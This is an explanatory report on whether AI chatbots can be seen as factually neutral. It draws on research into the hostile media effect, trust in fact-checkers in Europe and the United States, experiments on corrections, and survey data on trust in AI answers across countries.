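# Whether AI systems can be seen as factually neutral across political cultures

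## What does it mean for an AI system to be seen as factually neutral?

People increasingly ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini factual questions about politics, including how many migrants arrived last year, who controls a disputed town, and whether a minister's figure is right. Newspapers, public broadcasters, statistical offices and fact-checkers (organisations that publish verdicts on specific claims) have long answered such questions, and in many countries people disagree about which of them to believe. An AI system is *factually neutral* if it applies the same standard of evidence to a factual claim whichever side the claim helps. It has *perceived neutrality* if its readers judge that it does not favour a side, and it can have either quality without the other.

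In an invented example, unemployment was 6.0% when a government took office, rose to 8.5% in a recession a year later, and is 5.8% today. The claim that unemployment fell under this government is true, by 0.2 percentage points. A supporter will measure from the peak and report a fall of 2.7 points. An opponent may measure from the previous government's best year, when the rate was 5.1%, and report a rise. All three calculations are correct. The rate itself is open to argument, because official statistics normally count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so the rate can drop when discouraged people stop looking. The word "under" also suggests that the government caused the fall. And statistics can't settle whether lower unemployment was worth higher prices or more public debt.

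Factual neutrality covers the figure, the choice of period and the causal hint, because evidence bears on all three. A practical test is to swap the parties. A chatbot fails if it counts from the recession's peak when the left governs and from inauguration day when the right does, even if each number is accurate. A neutral system will still contradict one party more often if that party's politicians make more false claims in a given year. A system that contradicted both parties equally often in that year would commit *false balance*, presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on neutrality between them may have to let in worse information.

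Neutrality about values is a separate and harder problem. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Roughly, a chatbot is neutral in procedure if it follows rules that people can accept without sharing one view of the good life, neutral in aim if its developers do not set out to promote such a view, and neutral in effect if no view gains from its answers. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible, and the unemployment figure illustrates this because a true number published before an election helps somebody. Factual neutrality can therefore depend only on how a system handles evidence, not on who benefits from its answers.

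Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible because the political centre is itself a position and silence tends to favour whoever is already stronger. They settle for approximations and treat neutrality as a matter of degree. Their argument is strong for questions about what the government should spend, but weak for whether a given rate was 5.8%. It does apply to the choice of which facts to present, however. In one of their examples, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the chatbot replies that the current share is 30%. Some readers will take this as an endorsement of that share.

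What counts as a neutral answer also depends on the question. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a flowchart based on the reasoning of senior people interviewed from fields such as journalism, intelligence analysis and law. It classifies the user's question before anyone judges the reply. Under such a scheme, "Did unemployment fall between 2021 and 2025?" is purely factual. "Why did this government wreck the job market?" is loaded, and a neutral reply corrects the premise without overcorrecting. "Should the government have spent more on jobs?" is normative and needs a balanced answer that does not steer the reader. Two experts independently applied the rules to about 160 replies. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, slightly above the paper's threshold of 0.67. Their agreement on the direction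 of a reply's slant was 0.65, and they could choose only between the American left and right. Even trained judges using the same rules disagreed about some replies, and ordinary readers in different countries have no such rules to follow.

### Trust, perceived neutrality and reliance

Researchers need to measure separately whether people think a chatbot is even-handed, whether they believe it, and whether they use it. A person may think a chatbot is even-handed but not believe it because it makes mistakes, or think it leans left but use it every day because it is quick.

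*Trust* is a willingness to believe a source, and surveys usually measure it by asking people how much they trust the source or how reliable they find it. To measure perceived neutrality, researchers ask which way the source leans politically. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) asked Americans to rate ChatGPT on a five-point scale from strong right-wing to strong left-wing bias, then used each person's party to determine whether the perceived bias ran against them. It measured trust in AI's reliability separately. Other studies show people two answers side by side and ask which one leans further. Both methods measure *perceived slant*, the political direction in which readers say an answer leans. Averaging the ratings can mislead, because if half the readers see a strong left-wing bias and half see a strong right-wing one, the mean falls in the middle of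 the scale.

*Reliance* means acting on an answer without checking it, and behaviour is better evidence of it than opinion. In a study by Penn State researchers, people who trusted machines were more likely to give their credit card number to a computerised travel agent than to a human one. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, an analysis from the American think tank Brookings, reports that researchers have found people click on fewer links when a search returns an AI-written summary. This only suggests reliance, since a person who does not click may have lost interest rather than accepted the summary.

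In the experiment in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, people expressed more trust in human journalists than in AI journalists, yet saw the AI journalists as less biased. High trust in AI answers in a country therefore does not prove that people there consider the answers impartial, nor does seeing the answers as impartial prove that people trust them.

### Where a slant can enter a chatbot's answer

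A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. If one account of an event dominates that text, the model tends to reproduce it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, looked for articles from state media (outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences) in collections of web pages that developers use for training. Such articles made up 0.19% of English pages by 2025 and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last steep part of that rise happened mostly because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web text.

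In audits from 2023 and 2024, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. Its cross-national audit found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though this result is a correlation. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), which tested 11 newer models, the neutral point also changed with the language of the prompt.

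After this first training, people rate competing answers, and developers tune the model to produce the kind they prefer. Raters who share a political outlook can pass it on without meaning to, for instance by preferring answers that hedge certain claims with a phrase like "it is possible that". Developers can also shift a model's politics on purpose. In July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic, and the next day a new version named low fertility instead. Brookings considers fine-tuning the most likely cause of Grok's wider move to the right that summer.

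Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so their choice of sources can affect what they say. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media articles on territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. But answers do not always lean the same way as their sources. In 2025 Brookings tested Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. It cited only a handful of conservative outlets, yet scored left of centre on two political quizzes. The quizzes were mostly about values, so the results do not show how such sourcing affects factual answers.

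Finally, there are the developer's standing instructions, which the system places before every conversation and the user normally does not see. A single line in them can tell the model to avoid political opinions or to prefer certain sources. Fisher and colleagues point out that because models choose their words partly at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer on a particular occasion. The person who receives that answer cannot see how the model answers on average.

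### Why a fair answer may not look fair

Suppose a developer gets all of this right, and the chatbot reports that unemployment fell by 0.2 points, with a note on the recession. A well-known finding from social psychology gives reason to doubt that both supporters and opponents of the government will accept the answer as neutral.

The *hostile media effect* is the tendency of partisans on both sides to see the same report as biased against them. The original evidence comes from *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), in which Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Lebanon. Sixty-eight of the students were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 were neutral or mixed. They rated the programmes from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour),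 with 5 meaning fair. Pro-Arab students gave an average rating of 6.7, and pro-Israeli students gave 2.9.

Vallone and colleagues found support for two explanations. The first is that partisans apply different standards, so someone convinced that the truth lies almost wholly on one side will find an even-handed account unfair. The second is that partisans perceive different content. After watching the same tape, pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students reported 16%. The two groups still disagreed about bias when the researchers statistically controlled for these perceptions, so differing standards must have accounted for part of the disagreement. Within each camp, the students who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their own side.

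The study has limits that matter for chatbots. It had no independent measure of whether the coverage was fair, and the neutral students' average of 3.8 lay closer to the pro-Israeli rating. The same team found no general effect when it tested articles about the 1980 American presidential election after the vote, apparently because few of the participants still cared. Researchers have since replicated the original finding on subjects such as abortion and genetically modified food, with small to moderate effects. The problem should therefore arise much more on heated questions than on dull ones. It also follows that complaints from both sides, which editors sometimes take as a sign of balance, prove very little, since both fair and moderately slanted coverage can draw them.

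A second idea, the *machine heuristic*, points the other way. It is the mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine must be objective because it has no politics of its own. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) proposed it to explain an earlier experiment by Sundar and Clifford Nass. Participants read identical online news stories, believing that news editors, other users, the computer or they themselves had selected them. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. This is rather thin support for claims about AI neutrality. Participants rated quality, objectivity was proposed afterwards as an explanation, and their favourite source was "other users". The computer had also supposedly selected the stories, which is very different from writing an answer.

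Later work suggests that only some people hold the heuristic. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, also describe a negative version, in which people assume that machines cannot make nuanced judgements. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short factual tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Overall, the label made no significant difference to perceived bias. An analysis added afterwards found a difference between the two sources only among strong believers in the machine heuristic. A single tweet is limited evidence, but the result is consistent with a public that has grown used to AI text. Some readers may start out seeing a chatbot as more neutral merely because it is a machine, but its developers would be unwise to count on this.

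### Media systems and what surveys can compare

Readers bring expectations to a chatbot from the news they grew up with. These expectations are part of *political culture*, what people in a country or group commonly expect of politics, authority and the press, and they vary with the media system. In Sweden or Germany, strong public broadcasters aim to serve people of every party with the same facts. In the United States, commercial outlets with open party sympathies compete for audiences, and people get used to asking whose side a source is on. In Russia, China and Vietnam, the state controls the main outlets. Countries mix these types of media system. State Media Monitor, a database that Li and colleagues use, grades state and public media on seven levels of control, with editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC near one end and Russia's RT at the other. An outlet's classification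 can change. In 2025 the database reclassified the agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled.

Despite these differences, people in most places say they want news that doesn't favour a political party. Pew Research Center's *Publics Globally Want Unbiased News Coverage* (2018) reports a spring 2017 survey of 41,953 people in 38 countries. In the median country, 75% said it is never acceptable for a news organisation to favour one party, and 20% said it sometimes is. The share who said "never" reached 89% in Spain and was 78% in the United States.

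In Pew's survey, a median of 62% thought their news media did well at reporting accurately, but only 52% thought they covered political issues fairly. People evidently can consider a source accurate and still find it unfair, so accuracy alone may not make a chatbot look neutral. Politics divided opinion more than age, education or gender did. In Sweden, 82% of those who backed the governing parties found the coverage fair, against 58% of everyone else. In the United States, supporters of the governing Republicans were 34 points less likely than everyone else to find it fair. Pew compared supporters of the party in power with everyone else because "left" and "right" mean different things in different party systems. Research on AI has mostly not done this, and a left-right scale is of little use for judging how a chatbot looks in a country that divides over religion, region or loyalty to the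 ruling party.

The 75% figure also hides large differences between countries. In Pew Research Center's *Global publics want politically balanced news* (2018), India is the only country where more people accepted favouritism (41%) than ruled it out (25%), and a third of Indians gave no opinion. Indians may disagree with Spaniards about the press, but the question may also have made less sense to them, or the translated phrase for "favour" may have been milder. Education matters too. In Mexico, 79% of people with at least a secondary education said "never", against 56% of those with less, so two countries with the same attitudes at each level of schooling could still have different national figures if one population had more schooling. Habits of answering surveys also vary. In some places people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, and in others they avoid the ends of a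 scale, so results can differ between countries even when opinions are alike.

Sampling is a further difficulty, and a serious one for research on AI, because much of it recruits people online. In 2017, 61% of Australians got news on the internet every day, but only 20% of Senegalese did. Those shares have surely risen since, but where access is limited, an online sample will still lean towards the young, the urban and the educated. A comparison with Australia then compares a small section of one country's population with most of Australia's.

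Fear of answering may be the hardest problem, because the data don't show it. Pew found that people who trust their government tend to be more satisfied with their news media, and that the link was strongest in Vietnam, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In Sweden this probably reflects a general confidence in institutions. The same may be true in Vietnam, but only one party is legal there and the state controls the press, so people may instead think it safer to tell an interviewer that both are doing well. A question about favouring one party over others can also hardly mean the same thing in the two countries. A gap between groups inside one country is therefore usually safer evidence than a ranking of countries, though even that gap may be too small where people are afraid to answer.

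## Who trusts fact-checkers, and how does this differ between countries?

Fact-checking organisations judged political claims long before chatbots did. The practice began in the United States in the early 2000s, and *We Follow the Disinformation* counts 417 organisations in more than a hundred countries. Fact-checkers aim to be factually neutral, so how people have received them is a useful guide to what happens when a newcomer tries to become an *epistemic arbiter*, a source that the parties to a factual dispute accept as entitled to settle it.

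### Attitudes in six European countries

*How Politics Shape Views Toward Fact-Checking* (Lyons, Merola and colleagues, 2020) reports a February 2019 survey of 6,067 people, about a thousand each in Sweden, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. Respondents came from an online panel, with quotas for sex, age, education and region. They rated how familiar they were with fact-checking in journalism and how favourably they viewed it, both on six-point scales. They also said whether they wanted more or less of it, and answered yes-or-no questions about whether fact-checkers get the facts straight and whether they are unbiased.

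Most respondents liked the idea of fact-checking without knowing much about it. Average familiarity was 2.9 out of 6 and average favourability 4.4, and respondents generally wanted more fact-checking. But most did not believe that fact-checkers were unbiased, or even that they got the facts straight. Germans and Swedes were more likely to believe both than Spaniards, Italians, Poles or the French, and they were also more familiar with fact-checking. Lyons and colleagues point out that a person can reasonably want a job done even if the people doing it are imperfect. A survey that asks only whether people approve of fact-checking will therefore overstate how neutral the public thinks fact-checkers are.

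The researchers link the two northern countries' lead to their stronger public media and generally higher trust in institutions. This explanation fits what is known about these countries, but six countries are too few to test it.

To see who was favourable, Lyons and colleagues combined the four attitude questions into one score and estimated how it varied with three political measures: left-right position, opinion of the European Union, and satisfaction with democracy. They held age, sex, education, political interest and knowledge constant. The table gives the change in the score, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one step on each measure. Brackets mark estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

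| Country | One step to the right | One step more pro-EU | One step more satisfied with democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | −1.6 | +1.2 | +2.5 |
| Germany | −2.1 | +1.4 | +2.9 |
| Spain | −1.1 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| France | (−0.7) | (+0.7) | +2.2 |
| Italy | (−0.3) | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Poland | (+0.2) | +2.2 | (−0.1) |

Left-right position predicted attitudes in three countries. The other two measures, which Lyons and colleagues treat as signs of an "anti-elite" outlook, each did so in five, and at least one of them did in every country. But where left-right position mattered, its effect could be about as large. Other things being equal, a German at the far right of the ten-point scale would score about 19 points below one at the far left, similar to the 22-point gap between the most and least pro-EU Poles. The effects were modest overall, with all the variables together explaining 7% of the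 differences between people in Spain and 16% in Germany.

"Anti-elite" is an interpretation, because the survey did not measure hostility to elites directly. People can dislike the EU for other reasons, and dissatisfaction with democracy means different things in different places. In Poland, where a populist party was in government and the quality of democracy had declined, a dissatisfied respondent may have been a liberal worried about the courts, and a satisfied one may have been a populist. Lyons and colleagues suggest this may be why satisfaction predicted nothing there. Still, the two measures had almost no correlation with left-right position, so they do reflect a separate division. A study that sorted Italians or Poles only into left and right would have found almost no political difference in their views of fact-checkers.

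The two main explanations for these divisions are that people may extend their opinion of the media to anything that resembles it, or may react to verdicts against politicians they support. In the United States, fact-checkers have examined Republican statements more often than Democratic ones and have more often rated them false. Republicans may have made more false statements or more sensational ones, or fact-checkers may be biased in what they choose to check, and the party's supporters cannot easily tell which.

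The European data favour the first explanation, though not decisively. If people formed their opinions by reading fact-checks, politics should matter more among those who know the format well. Lyons and colleagues found that politics mattered about equally whether or not people knew the format. After accounting for political attitudes, they found that supporters of radical-right parties were no more hostile than people with no party. The remaining party differences were that supporters of some left-wing parties, such as Germany's Greens, were more favourable.

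People with opposed politics seem to want the same thing from the press. Moland, Custodi and Trenz (2025), in *Reinforcing or Rethinking?*, surveyed 4,521 people in Norway, Italy and Poland in 2023. Centrists and people at either political extreme did not differ significantly in how important they thought it was for journalists to be objective and accurate. The survey also asked whether newsrooms or independent organisations would do better fact-checking, but the article contradicts itself on the result, so it is little help in deciding who should check facts.

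### Party and fact-checkers in the United States

Pew Research Center asked Americans a related question in February and March 2019. Half of adults said that fact-checkers deal fairly with all sides, and 48% said that they tend to favour one (Walker and Gottfried, 2019, *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor...*). Among Republicans, 70% said that fact-checkers favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. Independents split almost evenly, but 65% of those leaning towards the Democrats called fact-checkers fair, compared with 37% of those leaning towards the Republicans.

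Both parties nevertheless saw fact-checkers as fairer than the press. Among Republicans, 89% said that news organisations in general favour one side, as did 57% of Democrats. Fact-checkers' advantage over the press was larger among Democrats, so the gap between the parties was 41 points for fact-checkers and 32 for news organisations. An arbiter can therefore seem fairer than the press to people of every party and still divide them more than the press does.

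Political knowledge does not seem to close the gap between Republicans and Democrats either. Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT surveyed 1,000 social media users about their trust in fact-checkers. Republicans who knew more about the news, reasoned more analytically and had better web skills were even more distrustful relative to Democrats, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Vallone, Ross and Lepper found a similar pattern among students who described themselves as better informed. In Sweden, Germany and Italy, by contrast, Lyons and colleagues found that people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were slightly more favourable to fact-checkers.

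The newer American evidence is less direct because it concerns journalists, not fact-checkers. In a December 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 24% of Republicans and people leaning Republican had at least a fair amount of confidence in journalists to act in the public's interest, compared with 61% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. This divide is similar to the one over fact-checkers and gives no reason to think that the latter has closed.

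In March 2022, 1,003 American adults rated labels from independent fact-checkers as more effective than labels from algorithms or other users, according to a summary in infoDOCKET's *Journalistic Interventions Matter*. Those ratings were opinions, and *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence on actual effects as mixed. However, one earlier experiment it cites found that fact-checkers' warnings deterred people from sharing false stories more than warnings from news media, the public or AI did.

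Habib, Elsharawy and Rahman (2024), in *I don't trust them*, looked for an organisation that Americans would accept whatever their politics. In August 2023 they showed 655 people headlines about COVID-19 vaccines and about Muslims, each with a warning from a named organisation. These organisations included a government health agency, CNN, Facebook, the World Health Organization, the National Association of Evangelicals and Poynter, a fact-checking non-profit. Conservatives generally had a lower opinion of them than liberals did. Ratings of Poynter did not vary detectably with politics, which is encouraging, but each participant judged only two organisations. Many people may also have had no prior opinion of Poynter, in which case the result would reflect unfamiliarity rather than shared trust.

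### Where people go to check a doubtful claim

People may think fact-checkers are fair without ever visiting their websites. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* comes closer to measuring behaviour. Its survey asked 97,055 people in many countries where they would usually go if they decided to check important online news that they suspected was false. They could name several sources. The most common answer was a news source they trust (38%), followed by official sources such as government websites (35%), search engines (33%) and fact-checking websites (25%). The five other options, which included AI chatbots, drew between 9% and 19% each, and 13% of people did not know.

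A quarter is a high share for websites with small regular audiences. Some people are probably reporting what they mean to do rather than what they do, since people tend to overstate how often and how carefully they check things.

The report's chapter *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* finds that people on the political right are less likely than others to name fact-checking sites, official sources or Wikipedia, but do not favour some other source instead.

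A larger divide separates people who can describe their politics from people who can't. When the Reuters Institute asked respondents to place themselves politically, 20% answered "don't know", more than chose the left (15%) or the right (15%). Of those who answered "don't know", 29% also did not know where they would check a doubtful claim, over twice the share in the whole sample. They were much less likely than others to name any of the leading sources. The gap was smallest for asking someone they know, looking at social media and reading other users' comments. People with little formal education were also less likely to name news media, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers. Studies that sort people by party or ideology can easily leave out the fifth of the public who give no usable answer about their politics.

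The differences between countries partly match those that Lyons and colleagues found. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where trust in news is relatively high, about half of respondents would turn to a news source. In France, Italy and Spain, both trust and the share who would turn to the news are lower. The Global Filipino Magazine's *More Filipinos now worried about fake news online than ever before* reports from the same survey that slightly more respondents in the Philippines would turn to government websites (40%) than to news outlets (37%). Such answers are hard to compare across countries, because checking a migration figure with an independent statistical office is quite different from checking it with a ministry that wants a particular answer or with a state-run fact-checking service.

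The Reuters Institute did not ask whether people consider fact-checkers impartial. Lyons and colleagues wrote in 2020 that research on that question covered only the United States and Europe. For Africa, Asia and Latin America, there is much better evidence on whether fact-checks change beliefs than on whether people consider fact-checkers impartial.

### Does distrust stop fact-checks from working?

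*When are Fact-Checks Effective?* (van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run in 16 European countries in the spring of 2022, with about a thousand people in each. Everyone in the main analysis read an invented news article in which a radical-right party from their own country claimed that asylum requests in Europe had risen dramatically in 2020. The article gave five times the real number of requests, which had fallen slightly during the pandemic. A control group read only the article, while the others also read a fact-check that gave the correct trend with figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Half of the fact-checks named the party, and each came from either the country's public broadcaster or an invented independent organisation called EuroFacts.

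Participants then estimated what had happened to asylum requests, from 1 (strongly decreased) to 5 (strongly increased). Those who had read a fact-check answered 1.29 points lower than the control group, and the effect appeared in all 16 countries. The effect was 1.40 points among people who said they would never vote for the party and still 1.04 points among its firmest supporters. Naming the party made no difference, even among its supporters.

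The choice of fact-checker made no difference on average either, but it did matter to people who distrusted the public broadcaster. The published estimates imply that among people with no trust in the broadcaster, its fact-check lowered belief in the claim by about 1.0 point, while the one from EuroFacts lowered it by 1.2. Among people who trusted the broadcaster completely, its fact-check lowered belief by about 1.5 points, so its effect was roughly a third smaller among those with no trust.

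A country's average trust in its public broadcaster did not predict how well fact-checks worked there. Fact-checks had a somewhat larger effect in Italy than in Germany, even though Lyons and colleagues had found that Italians accepted fact-checkers less than Germans did. National surveys of trust are evidently a poor guide to where corrections will succeed.

An effect of 1.29 points on a five-point scale is very large, partly because of the study's design. The researchers planted the false belief only minutes before correcting it, made everyone in the treatment groups see the correction, and asked about the belief immediately afterward. EuroFacts also had no history for anyone to resent. Beliefs that people already hold should be harder to change.

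Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 real fact-checks in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, using two of them in all four countries. On average, a fact-check reduced belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, whereas exposure to the claim had raised belief by less than 0.07. The effects varied little between countries, and most were still detectable more than two weeks later.

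COVID-19 vaccines were a harder test, because many people already had firm views on them. In June and July 2021, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023), in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, surveyed 10,600 people in Brazil, Mexico, Peru, Nigeria, South Africa, India, Indonesia, France, Germany and the United States. Each participant went through three trials, each about a different false claim. Two of the claims were used in every country: that the Gates Foundation profits from distributing vaccines and that mRNA vaccines alter DNA. The third was a claim popular in the participant's own country. In each trial, the participant saw nothing, the false claim alone, or the claim followed by a published fact-check.

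The fact-checks raised the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.16 on a four-point scale. That is about 5% of the scale's range, compared with 15% in Porter and Wood's four countries and 32% in the asylum experiment. Beliefs changed least among the third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines. Porter and colleagues did not find that fact-checks backfired in any country, or that they made unvaccinated people more willing to get a vaccine. In the seven countries where they could interview people again two weeks later, 39% of the gain remained, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

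Results from China point the same way but are weaker. In *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?*, the share of young Chinese participants who disbelieved one false story rose from 43% to 65% after a fact-check, while it hardly changed in a group that saw none. But only 19% of the second group disbelieved the story at the start, so the groups were too different for the comparison to show how much of the change the fact-check caused.

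How long corrections last is less certain. Scimex's *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly* summarises American research that found immediate effects but little sign of lasting ones, possibly because people saw so much other news about the pandemic. Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023), in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, tested articles from CrossCheck, a joint project of French newsrooms during the 2017 election, and found that they still reduced belief in rumours after a week. The articles worked much better on Americans than on French readers, who had relevant knowledge and political beliefs of their own. Showing the logos of one, four or seven newsrooms on an article made no difference. Habib and colleagues recommend that warnings cite several fact-checkers to avoid looking biased. The logo result is a reason to test that recommendation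 before relying on it, although Fazio and colleagues measured belief and memory, not perceived bias.

### How people can distrust a fact-checker and still change their minds

In 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022, Martel and Rand tested whether fact-checkers' warnings work on people who distrust fact-checkers. Participants saw true and false news posts, and in the treatment groups most of the false ones carried a warning. The warnings reduced belief in the labelled posts by 27.6% overall, but by only about half as much (12.9%) among people with low trust in fact-checkers. They reduced willingness to share the posts by 24.6% overall and by about a third less (16.7%) in the low-trust group.

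Distrust should weaken the effect of a fact-check without cancelling it. Suppose a reader thinks a claim by her party is 60% likely to be true. She believes that fact-checkers would call it false 90% of the time if it were false, but also 30% of the time if it were true, because they dislike her party. If they call it false, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new probability of (0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9), or 33%. A more trusting reader, who thinks they would wrongly reject a true claim only 5% of the time, ends at about 8%. The distrustful reader still lowers her estimate, by about half as much. She should ignore the verdict only if she thinks fact-checkers are equally likely to reject her party's claims whether they are true or false, and most people who say that fact-checkers favour one side need not believe anything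 that extreme.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists five possible explanations for Martel and Rand's result. One that fits this calculation well is that people may trust fact-checkers' skill but distrust how they choose what to check. A Republican who thinks fact-checkers ignore Democratic falsehoods can still accept that a particular Republican claim is false. In the unemployment example, he may agree that the rate is 5.8% but object that nobody checked the other party's figures. Pew's question about favouring one side would detect his complaint, but an experiment on a single claim would not.

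Another explanation is that some distrust is *expressive*. People may say that fact-checkers are biased mainly because party leaders say so, and treat the question as a chance to show loyalty. If most of the distrust were expressive, the 70% in Pew's survey would overstate sincere distrust. The researchers also suggest that people worry about their reputation if they share a story marked as false, which could explain why distrust weakened the effect of warnings less for sharing than for belief. The last two possibilities are that people recognise one headline as false while staying sceptical of fact-checkers in general, and that a warning prompts them to look harder at the headline and find their own reasons to doubt it. The experiments do not show which of these explanations matters most.

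The form of the correction may also matter. A warning label gives only a verdict, so readers must judge it mostly by who issued it. The fact-check in the 16-country experiment gave Eurostat's figures, which readers could assess without trusting the fact-checker. This may be why distrust reduced the correction's effect less there than in Martel and Rand's experiments. However, the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies also differ in country, topic and measure of trust.

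A correction may also make people doubt true statements as well as false ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested six ways of countering misinformation in a study that included 2,008 Americans and 2,147 Poles. In the United States, five of the six reduced belief in false statements, but several also made people less willing to believe true ones. If an experiment measures only belief in a falsehood, as the asylum study did, we cannot tell whether readers became better informed or just more suspicious.

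### What to expect of a new arbiter

People will probably judge a new arbiter by what it resembles before they have much experience of it. Europeans who barely knew fact-checking were already divided over it along political lines. An arbiter that looks like part of the establishment should therefore meet distrust from people who dislike the establishment, and in countries such as Italy and Poland, a left-right scale will not identify these people. People may also trust a new arbiter more at first than they will later. EuroFacts, which was invented, and Poynter, which is not widely known, did well with people who disliked better-known institutions. Once an arbiter has publicly contradicted well-known politicians, their supporters have a new reason to call it biased.

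An AI system's corrections should work better than its reputation suggests. In these experiments, corrections had about half to three quarters as much effect on hostile groups as on friendlier ones, and a system that shows its evidence may do better than one that only announces a verdict. If an AI system's corrections failed completely among people who think it biased, that would be very different from the results for human fact-checkers. Corrections will mostly change what people believe about the particular claim, and are unlikely to change votes, vaccination decisions or opinions of the system itself.

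Someone can accept a fact-checker's correction about asylum figures and still deny that the organisation has any right to settle the matter. Fact-checkers have often changed minds without being accepted as arbiters, and in the United States most Republicans in 2019 would not have accepted them as such. An arbiter's lack of acceptance matters most outside experiments, where nobody has to read its corrections. Researchers show fact-checks to people who would not have looked for them, presumably including some of the fifth of the public who can't place themselves politically and seldom turn to any established source. A chatbot that these people already use for other things could reach them more easily than a fact-checking website does, if they ask it.

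## Do people in different countries trust AI answers and see them as impartial?

Researchers have asked people in dozens of countries whether they trust chatbots, but very rarely whether they see them as impartial, so almost all the evidence on perceived neutrality comes from the United States.

### How many people trust AI answers

The broadest figures come from the Digital News Report, for which the Reuters Institute surveyed nearly 100,000 people online in 48 countries and territories in January and February 2026. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. These average 20% only if users make up about 11% of the sample, so "users" must mean roughly the 10% of people who get news from a chatbot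 each week, not the much larger number who use one for any purpose.

Trust in AI answers is well below average in Britain. Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, reports that 6% of people there trusted AI answers, compared with 30% who trusted the news. Each week, 4% of Britons and 6% of Americans got news from a chatbot, compared with 12% of Greeks and 14% of South Koreans. The Reuters Institute found that people in countries with more trust in chatbots also used them more for news, and that this link was considerably stronger than for social media.

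The level of trust depends heavily on what people are asked. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people each in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States in June and July 2025. In Britain, 20% said they trusted ChatGPT, over three times the share of Britons who said about half a year later that they trusted chatbots for news. Among people who had recently seen an AI-written answer at the top of their search results, 50% across the six countries trusted such answers and 20% distrusted them. Trust in these answers was lowest in Britain, but more people there trusted them than distrusted them.

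The word "news" probably explains part of the difference. In the six countries, 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by humans. Someone who would never get the news from ChatGPT may still believe its answer about the unemployment rate. The 20% in the Digital News Report is therefore likely to be too pessimistic a guide to whether AI can settle factual disputes.

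A newer survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), asked directly about factual questions and added Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six countries. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. The shares were similar for advice (76%) and news (72%), and few users expressed outright distrust. But in the original six countries only 18% of people had used AI for factual questions in the previous week, so the 75% describes a self-selected minority.

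Those users don't necessarily think AI is better than other sources. When Simon's team asked why people use it, 64% chose getting answers faster and more easily, and 56% chose being able to ask in ordinary language. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than from elsewhere. Most users seem to regard the answers as good enough, which is much weaker than accepting a chatbot as an authority on what is true.

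Tobitt reports that 42% of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original sources, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. People who click through from chatbots are more likely to say they want to verify the news or learn about the source than people who click through from search engines or social media. If people click as often as they say, this suggests they rely on the answers less than the trust figures imply. But clicking is a poor measure of doubt, since in the 2025 survey 46% of those who trusted AI search answers regularly followed the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. Simon and colleagues suggest that people may click to learn more, or may come to trust the answers because they have seen them match the sources.

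### Does distrust of the press lead people to trust AI?

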